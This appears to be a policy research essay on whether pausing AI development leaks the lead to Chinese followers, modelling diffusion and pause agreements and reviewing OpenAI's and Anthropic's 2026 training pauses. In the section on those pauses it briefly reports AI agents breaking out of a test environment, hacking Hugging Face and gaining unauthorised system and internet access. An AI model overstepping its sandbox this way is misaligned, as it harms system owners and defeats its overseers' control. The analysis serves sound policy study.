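Other estimates are similar. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said in June 2026 that the American lead was six to nine months (Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026). The British government put the lag of leading Chinese open-weight models at about eight months (IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*). DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model was about three to six months behind (quoted in CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*). Epoch dates models by public release, and ChinaTalk would add about two months to the gap because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

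All these figures describe the past. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes between how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level and how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. A government planning a slowdown needs the second number, which is a forecast. In June 2026, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Z.ai, predicted that before the end of the year China would have a model on par with Anthropic's Mythos, which was announced in April (ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*). But his forecast assumed that American companies would keep releasing models, so it doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would move if those companies stopped.

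### How much of their progress depends on the leader

ChinaTalk uses figures from IFP, a think tank, to estimate how far behind Chinese developers would be without American work to learn from. The top American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. Based on how abilities have grown with compute, IFP expects that advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observed. ChinaTalk suspects the total benefit of following is somewhat larger, since followers also gain from theft, cheaper data and news of promising techniques.

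Sixteen is four doublings, so IFP's conversion makes each doubling of compute worth 3.25 months:

13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months

Recovering 6.5 months is therefore like quadrupling a Chinese developer's compute. That is consistent with Ho's guess that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. He bases this partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. The reduction was several-fold on a set of hard science questions and far larger on a mathematics test, so he is wary of relying on any one benchmark. IFP also used the R1 experiments, so the two estimates are not independent.

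The estimate is more sensitive to its inputs. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates ten times the compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would be worth 14 to 29 months, and the observed lag of only seven months would need explaining. National totals imply a smaller lead. A Federal Reserve analysis cited by Just Security gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of 5.3. IFP's conversion turns that into a lead of only about eight months, which is so close to the observed lag that diffusion would have almost nothing to explain. The figure for top developers is probably better, because national totals include chips that no frontier developer uses. Still, other defensible inputs would change the 6.5-month estimate to anything from about one month to more than 20.

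Commentators also disagree about why the lag has been steady. America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* attributes it to a repeated cycle in which Chinese developers distil an American model and release their own a few months later. Ho thinks the lag has stayed about the same because the compute gap has too. Both explanations fit the record, but if the institute is right, Chinese progress would falter soon after American releases stopped. On Ho's account, it would continue at whatever pace Chinese chips allowed, though it would slow somewhat because he thinks copying also contributes.

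Anthropic's new safeguards against distillation may help to settle this. If they work and the lag grows during 2027, diffusion probably mattered a lot. But the US government moved to tighten chip restrictions in November 2026, and those could also lengthen the lag, making the two effects hard to separate.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), whose author works at the AI developer Zyphra, gives a reason to expect a smaller effect. Distilled answers mostly prepare a model for later training, and the large gains come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. Chinese developers could also pay experts at home to write the preparatory material, but they prefer distillation because it is cheaper and easier. On this view, losing access to new American models would raise a follower's costs more than it would block its progress.

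The essay *America First* considers the opposite possibility, that the United States might slow the whole world by slowing itself, without a treaty, if Chinese progress depends heavily on public American models. The author calls this speculation and asks for a measurement of what proportion of a foreign model's abilities comes from American models, which no one has made yet.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

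A simple illustrative model shows how much this unknown proportion matters. The unit of progress is one month of the leader's normal work. A follower is *G* months behind and has been moving at the leader's pace. A share *d* of its speed comes from diffusion and the rest, 1 − *d*, from its own research.

Now the leader halts. The follower's own research continues unchanged, but diffusion shrinks in proportion to the remaining gap. When the gap has halved, diffusion contributes only half as much as before. With *g* for the remaining gap,

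follower's speed = (1 − *d*) + *d* × (*g* ÷ *G*)

Adding up the progress until *g* reaches zero gives the time the follower needs to catch up:

(*G* ÷ *d*) × ln(1 ÷ (1 − *d*)) months

The follower in the table starts six months behind the leader. The table also shows what happens if the leader halts for exactly six months. The last column uses the leakage rate defined at the start, measured here in terms of progress.

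| Share from diffusion, *d* | Time to catch up | Lead left after six months | Follower's progress in six months | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 6 months | none | 6 months' worth | 0% |
| 0.5 | 8.3 months | 1.3 months | 4.7 months' worth | −21% |
| 0.81 | 12.3 months | 1.9 months | 4.1 months' worth | −31% |

The leakage rate is negative in the lower rows because the follower does less than it would have if the leader had carried on. The leader still loses most of its lead in every row.

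IFP estimates that distillation recovers half of the 13-month lead. This does not directly imply that *d* = 0.5, because *d* is a share of the follower's current speed rather than of a lead.

A leader that slows down without stopping can do much better. At half speed, it would lose its six-month lead after a year if the follower relied entirely on its own research. With *d* at 0.5, the follower would keep getting closer but never pass the leader. With *d* at 0.81, the lead would settle at about 2.3 months, because the leader would still move faster than the follower could without help.

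In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) builds a fuller version of this model, in which both countries' compute grows and better AI models speed up research. He starts at a future point when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research, so his results do not describe the companies of 2026. The follower in his model is also six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion and takes 12 months to catch a halted leader.

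Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and worked backward to the share of diffusion, 81%, that would make them consistent. Because that share was fitted rather than measured, the close match with the 12.3 months in the table is not a confirmation. In the version with constant speeds, the same 12 months would imply a share of 94% if the lag were four months and 58% if it were eight. All three lags are within the range Epoch observed.

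Gan also varies how much the follower depends on the leader while keeping the six-month lag. A follower that gets 41% of its initial progress from diffusion catches up in 7.6 months, while one that gets none from diffusion takes six. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no need for diffusion takes only 4.4 months. It can make the same progress faster than the leader did because chips have since become more plentiful.

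A follower's dependence helps the leader most if the leader can also cut off the supply. In the simple model, if all diffusion stopped on the day of the halt, the follower would have only its own research and would need *G* ÷ (1 − *d*) months to catch up, which is 12 months when *d* is 0.5 and almost 32 when it is 0.81. No leader could stop diffusion completely, because competitors have already downloaded papers and collected answers. Gan finds a smaller benefit from halving the rate of diffusion, which lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9.

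### Holding models back instead of slowing research

The follower in these models learns from everything the leader knows. In practice, followers learn much more from what the leader releases than from what it keeps private, so ChinaTalk treats a delay in releases separately from a slowdown in development.

Suppose American companies keep researching at full speed but hold each new model for an extra six months of safety testing. Chinese developers that depend heavily on released models would get each one six months later and might fall almost six months further behind the companies' internal models. Those that depend only on their own research would keep their pace and catch up with the models the public can buy. The American companies would keep their technical lead either way, but in the second case they could lose many customers. The real outcome is probably somewhere between these two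 cases, since some internal work can get out before release through staff, gossip and spies.

A release delay would also distort the usual measurements. Epoch compares released models, so in the second case its index would show the American lead disappearing even though nothing had changed inside the laboratories.

Delaying a model's release is a weaker safeguard if the danger lies in the research itself, because the company could keep using the unreleased model to build its successor. Outsiders would also know less about what that model could do. IFP warns that a growing gap between internal and public models could concentrate power in the companies that have the internal ones.

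A limit on compute would slow development, but perhaps by less than people expect. If each doubling of compute is worth 3.25 months of progress, American developers would lose about 3.25 months of their lead by giving up half their compute, and 6.5 months by giving up three-quarters. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would take away a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. But the larger cut would erase almost all of the observed gap, so the conclusion depends on the limit being moderate or on Chinese developers slowing down too.

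IFP proposes a milder approach. Once the riskiest automated research passed an agreed threshold, developers would move chips and staff from it to safety research, new applications or serving customers. A company doing this could still improve its models faster than it does today. Followers would find more American products to use and learn from, but fewer methods from automated research.

### Why a pause agreement becomes harder to keep

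If a country that slows down alone loses most of its lead, two countries might prefer to stop together. Gan's main result is that such an agreement becomes harder to sustain the longer it lasts, even if both sides keep it.

During the pause neither country's models improve, so the visible gap stays the same. But both keep installing chips, and in Gan's example their compute doubles every six months. If the follower secretly restarted on the first day, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen models. If it restarted after honoring the pause for a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors who take ten months to discover a secret restart would therefore catch one that began on the first day before the follower drew level, but not one that began a year later.

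To work out when the agreement fails, Gan uses a game like the earlier one about racing. A lasting joint pause is worth 2.5 points to each country and an open race is worth 1. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time the other side restarts and it gets 1. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught reaches about 32%:

0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2 ≈ 2.5

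Cheating would still succeed about two times in three, so a government that wanted to prevent it, rather than just make it unprofitable, would need much closer monitoring.

As the time available for catching a cheat shrinks, the two countries must spend more on inspections to keep the chance of catching one at 32%. Neither will spend more than the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement compared with a race. In Gan's example, inspection costs reach this limit after 18.9 months, when a secret restart would take 6.9 months to succeed.

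The agreement would hold longer, until at least month 31.8, if inspections cost half as much, but neither country would sign it if they cost twice as much. Cooperation would be worth more and would last until month 25.5 if both countries did the same verified safety research during the pause.

Gan chose these values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. He also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes its frozen models. But in his calculations, a leader that paused for the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses the top human experts, because its research is much faster. The follower's cheating would therefore not be decisive if only that milestone mattered.

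The direction of the result is more convincing than the dates, and it suggests that an agreement should also cover chip growth. In Gan's equations, the time needed for a secret restart falls only because compute grows. Two countries could therefore keep that time from falling by agreeing to stop adding chips as well, but such an agreement would be far more expensive.

The agreement also depends on diffusion. When diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the agreement lasts 2.5 months instead of 18.9. When it supplies none, the agreement never starts at the assumed cost of inspections. So if Chinese developers need little from American ones, American developers would lose their lead quickly by pausing, and a joint pause would also be harder to arrange.

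### Reasons a follower might not slow down

Both the simple model and Gan's keep the follower's own effort fixed. But a follower might invest more once the leader stops, like the outsider that entered the race when its chance of winning rose from 20% to 50%. In the simple model with *d* at 0.5, a follower that increased its own research by 54% on the day of the halt would catch up in six months, the same time it would take if it had never needed the leader. With *d* at 0.81, it would have to do about 3.4 times as much research as before to catch up in that time.

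A Chinese developer could not get that increase with money alone. Ho thinks the gap in abilities is unlikely to narrow much for two or three years, because export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy and domestic factories cannot expand quickly. Idle American chips would loosen this constraint if Chinese companies could rent them.

The Chinese government may not want to race for the lead. Astral Codex Ten describes a "fast follow" strategy, in which China accepts models one or two years behind the American ones for about a decade. Meanwhile, it builds up its chip industry and puts the models it has into factories, robots and weapons. A government content with this plan has less reason to hurry when the leader stops. But China may have settled for second place because first place looked out of reach, and an American pause would make first place look reachable.

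Open-weight models are another reason to expect rivals to slow less. The simple model already accounts for the released models and papers that remain available when an American company stops, but it leaves out what followers learn from each other. Chinese developers publish the weights of most of their best models, so an improvement by one can soon help the rest. Followers that share their work may therefore advance much faster than any of them could alone, and each would depend less on the American leader than it appears to.

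Followers may also lag partly because they wait for materials that leaders get first. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* suggests that this wait, rather than weaker research, can explain why they are "months behind." For a few months after a halt, followers would still receive materials made for the leader. After that, someone would have to pay for new ones.

A halt could slow followers in ways the models also leave out. If the best-informed company stopped because it had found something alarming, other developers and their governments might take the danger more seriously. Investors might also conclude the field had become less promising. Neither reaction is predictable enough to quantify, and the chance to take the lead could outweigh either one.

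### Whether biology depended on its leading laboratories

Biologists elsewhere learned from the leading laboratories' papers and plasmids, but nobody seems to have measured how much their own work depended on these, or whether it slowed during a pause.

There are reasons to doubt that the flow of materials and findings from the leading laboratories slowed much. A laboratory could keep using a plasmid it had already received, even if the sender had stopped its experiments. The leading laboratories also kept publishing on work that the pauses did not cover, and the H5N1 methods appeared in print during the pause on that research. The 1974 moratorium lasted less time than many experiments take to reach a journal.

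Dependence on Western publications may have mattered more for the Soviet weapons programme, whose scientists seemed to be behind and so had more to gain from reading other people's papers. If they did rely on those papers, the moratorium would have given them slightly less to copy, and their work would have continued more slowly, which is the opposite of leakage. No evidence confirms this, and the American ban on funding certain experiments was aimed at a different danger.

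The sceptic's argument overlooks an uncertainty in comparing the two fields. Leakage in biology may have been low partly because followers had less to build on when the leaders paused. If AI followers depend on their leaders even more, as estimates of distillation suggest, this difference, taken alone, would reduce leakage from an AI slowdown.

### Losing the lead without leakage

In the simple model, halting slowed a dependent follower as well, but it still cost the leader most of its lead.

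Gan's calculations suggest that losing the advantage can affect safety too. He assumes that the follower learns about safety at half the leader's rate. Considering only the leader's models, a domestic limit on monthly risk lowers the chance of a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. When the follower is racing, the same limit raises the total chance, counting both countries' models, from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down most when models are most dangerous, which lets the less careful follower catch up. The percentages come from a deliberately grim scenario, and other kinds of limit lower the total. But a government could make the world less safe in this way without causing any work to move abroad.

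Leakage can also happen without erasing the lead. If one American company stops and its researchers and chips go to an equally advanced American company, most of the paused work may leak, but the United States stays as far ahead of China as before. If much of the paused computing instead went to a foreign developer two years behind, and that developer moved at twice the leader's normal pace for six months while the leader stood still, it would still be a year behind.

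## What moved when AI companies paused their own work

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training in 2026 while their competitors carried on. These pauses are the closest thing to a direct test of the sceptic's forecast. But each company chose what to stop and when to resume, and most of what outsiders know about the pauses comes from the companies themselves.

### OpenAI's two training pauses

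In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, then restarted the jobs one by one as it secured them. For two weeks, it also paused *reinforcement learning* on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores.

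OpenAI described these steps on 18 August, after the two weeks had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no end date, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The pause covered research, so customers could keep using the models they had.

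OpenAI began a broader pause on 20 September, after a model in training found a configuration error that let it reach the internet. The company stopped frontier training and used teams of its own AI agents to look for other weaknesses in its research systems, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

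Early news coverage gave a different reason. Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, linked the decision to incidents on US government websites. OpenAI had disclosed those incidents a few hours earlier. OpenAI's later account is more specific about the fault and the date, but the fault and the incidents may both have influenced the decision.

In late September, Reuters also reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. OpenAI was still holding the model back when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November. This was a delayed release rather than a training pause, and OpenAI still had other new models to sell. In early December, it agreed to supply Astra and Sol 6.2, another model, to a coding tool owned by SpaceX.

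### Anthropic's pauses and its delayed model

Anthropic's summer pauses also followed incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, the company said it had paused outside organisations' cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also stopped using its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training, but some environments remained closed until staff could review them or install better monitoring.

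Anthropic had slowed some work in the spring, before these incidents came to light. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month so staff could find and repair faulty ones. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

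The longest delay began in November, when Anthropic postponed *pretraining* its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of building a model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He wrote that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted time to improve the model's behaviour and better protect its weights. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company has also suspended the general release of new frontier models and will extend the training delay if its safety work is not far enough along by January.

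| Company and period | What stopped | What continued | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–August | reinforcement learning on models for release, for two weeks; the largest planned run until 28 August | smaller runs and evaluations | mostly resumed; some small runs still on hold on 1 September |
| OpenAI, 20 September–1 October | frontier training and internal use of frontier models | security testing by AI agents | resumed, without live internet access |
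| OpenAI, since late September | release of GPT-6.1 Astra | sales of other models | still on hold on 18 November |
| Anthropic, summer | outside cybersecurity tests; higher-risk training environments for several weeks | lower-risk training | tests and most training resumed; some environments still closed on 31 August |
| Anthropic, since November | pretraining of the next model; general release of new frontier models | smaller-scale research; existing products | still in force in early December |

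### Who knew about the pauses

A rival cannot start a project in response to a pause it has not heard about. OpenAI described its two-week pause only after it had ended, although Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) had reported on 7 August that the company was slowing work on one model. Anthropic first described many details of its spring slowdown at the end of August.

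The September pause became public on the 25th, five days after it began. OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. A competitor relying on these announcements could therefore have spent four weeks planning around a pause that lasted 11 days.

Employees knew about the pause much sooner, so they had more time to react. Customers might leave without knowing about it, just because a competitor had released something better.

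### Staff and customers

OpenAI did not mention any departures caused by the pauses in its posts of 18 August and 1 September, and neither did Anthropic in its post of 31 August. This is weak evidence that nobody left, because companies seldom advertise such losses. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a small increase. At the two-year retention rates of 67% for OpenAI and 80% for Anthropic, the normal losses would be:

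OpenAI over 11 days: 1 − 0.67^(11/730) ≈ 0.6%

Anthropic over six weeks: 1 − 0.80^(42/730) ≈ 1.3%

Out of 1,000 OpenAI researchers, about six would leave in 11 days without a pause. If nine left instead, the extra three might have gone because of the pause or by chance. Some people would also wait to collect a bonus or finish a job interview, and leave after the pause ended.

Shifting staff or resources to safety work within the same company is not leakage. At Anthropic, dozens of engineers who had worked on making its models more capable moved to safety, monitoring and related teams, and more than 100 others were in the process of moving, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI also shifted resources towards safety in August, Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*.

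A pause might even help a company recruit. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He has an obvious interest in saying this, but it is consistent with the employees' statement of July 2026.

Neither company reported in those posts that customers had switched because of a pause. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost half between the second and third quarters, which included its summer pauses. That rules out a mass departure, but some customers may still have left or bought less because of the pauses.

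In August OpenAI said it would stop supplying a large customer, the SpaceX-owned coding tool Cursor, because it doubted that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It reversed this decision in December, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026), which uses the tool's new name. The dispute doesn't count as a customer switching suppliers, because OpenAI was the one trying to end the contract, and its reasons were unrelated to the pauses.

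Anthropic is more likely to lose customers from suspending new releases than it was from its training pauses. Most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, so the effect may take several months to appear.

### Rivals' projects and work inside the companies

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay. Google must have started most of this work before OpenAI's September pause became public, because the first release came about three weeks afterwards and a frontier model takes weeks or months to train before testing begins. The releases therefore count as a continuation of existing work rather than an attempt to take advantage of competitors' pauses.

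The same applies to models that xAI and Chinese developers released in the weeks around the pauses, unless someone finds evidence that the pauses changed their plans. A developer could have brought forward the release of a model it had already trained, but a researcher would need its release schedule from before the pause to show that.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, expected others to reach the same point even without a pause to help them. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him on the need to prepare for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

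There is better evidence that caution spread from one company to another. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack led it to investigate, and that it found incidents of its own. It then paused some of its work. Anthropic was responding to news of the attack rather than to OpenAI's pause, but a rival did slow down after a leading company reported a danger.

The cybersecurity tests that Anthropic paused could hardly have moved to a competitor, because nobody can test an unreleased Claude model without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic describes the pause in its own tests as brief, so it may have done some of the testing itself while its outside partners waited, but it does not say whether it did.

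It is harder to tell what the companies did with the computing power freed by the pause. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later training stages anyway. If so, the delay would be partly an ordinary gap between projects. Another commenter thought an employee would expose a fake pause. But a company could describe its delay truthfully and still lose less time than the announcement suggests.

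According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research will make up some, but by no means all, of the lost time. If researchers used the six weeks to find improvements that later saved two weeks of training, the next model would be four weeks late.

### Why these pauses prove little

The pauses were too short to show which explanation of leakage is right. Almost nobody could set up a project elsewhere in 11 days, so the sceptic and someone who thinks the length of a pause matters most would both have predicted little leakage.

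These pauses are also too short to show how much followers depend on the leader. In the simple model of a follower six months behind, suppose the leader halts completely for six weeks. A follower that does not rely on the leader makes 42 days' worth of progress in that time. One that gets half its speed from diffusion makes about 40 days' worth, and one that gets 81% makes about 38. Nobody could detect a difference of two to four days by comparing test scores for models released months apart.

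Partial pauses leave even less movement of researchers and chips to measure. OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the summer, and Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research now. If a company stops one large run and gives the chips to ten smaller ones, its researchers have little reason to leave and its competitors have no idle chips to rent.

The companies could also end their pauses whenever they liked. If OpenAI had seen its best researchers leaving in September, it might have restarted training sooner. A voluntary pause is therefore most likely to last when it causes little leakage, and one that causes a lot may end before outsiders notice. Axios notes that in February Anthropic had withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause if its models became too capable to control. Its staff and investors therefore had little reason to expect a long pause regardless of the consequences.

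Only Anthropic's pretraining delay came with a public restart date, and that date is provisional. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that OpenAI gave no restart date in September and said it expected to need further pauses. But OpenAI had just ended one pause after two weeks and was repairing specific faults, so its employees could reasonably expect to resume soon, much as the H5N1 researchers expected to in 2012.

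These pauses were in one respect a harder test than the biology pauses, because OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped while strong competitors nearby were hiring, whereas leading biologists in several countries agreed to stop together. If a similar pause lasted a year and still caused few departures, that would be evidence against the sceptic's view.

The slowdown Amodei wants differs from what his company has done so far. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed slowing the improvement of AI models enough for safety work to keep up, which could take years. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as he wrote in November. A few weeks' delay at one company reveals little about how investors and engineers would respond to an indefinite slowdown across the industry.

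Some of the new safety requirements could tell us more, because they have no planned end. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. Even if that applied to all of its computing, which it does not, IFP's conversion would put the loss at less than a month of progress:

3.25 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 0.9 months

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI explains that it also wants to require structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, though it can use the model for safety research meanwhile. These measures are small, but a researcher who dislikes them cannot expect them to end in two weeks.

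### What to record during the next pause

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Predictable pauses would also be easier to study, because researchers could record what each company was doing beforehand instead of reconstructing it from memory after an unexpected incident.

Staff records should include the date each person resigned, their team and their next employer. A company could then use the same method as the stem cell study by Furman and colleagues, comparing paused teams with similar teams that kept working. This would still miss people who left an active team because they expected it to be paused next. Researchers should keep counting departures for at least a year, and also count applicants who turned the company down.

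Records of computing use by project would show whether a pause was fake. If a company takes 50,000 chips off a large training run and moves 30,000 of them to smaller runs meant to make its models more capable, the pause has freed only 20,000 chips for anything else. The company should also report whether it rented any of those 20,000 to a competitor, because that could cause leakage even if no one changed jobs.

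The hardest information to get is what rivals would have done without the pause. Each developer could file a dated list of planned training runs with an independent body, which would later compare it with the runs that took place. Runs added after a competitor paused would be possible leakage, while runs already on the list would be a continuation of existing plans. Developers should not exchange these lists directly, partly because of antitrust law. They might also list runs they did not intend to carry out, so the body would need to check the lists against orders for chips and data.

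A law could produce some of these records as a side effect. Amodei proposes that developers assess the risks of every new frontier model before training starts, according to UA.News. If companies had to file those assessments with a regulator, the regulator would have a dated record of training starts across the country, though not of those by developers in China.

Outside evaluators can already see some of the relevant material. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements giving four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, access to material such as partly trained models, source code and training data. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, their first assessments concern safety, and OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports. Nobody has asked the evaluators to track departures, customers or competitors' plans.

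To measure how much customer business it lost, the company would need weekly figures on how much each large client used its models, including clients who also bought from a competitor. A client may keep its contract but send most of its new work elsewhere, so counting cancellations would miss much of the loss. Anthropic could start collecting these figures now, so that if it extends its training delay beyond January, it can see whether clients then begin to move their work.
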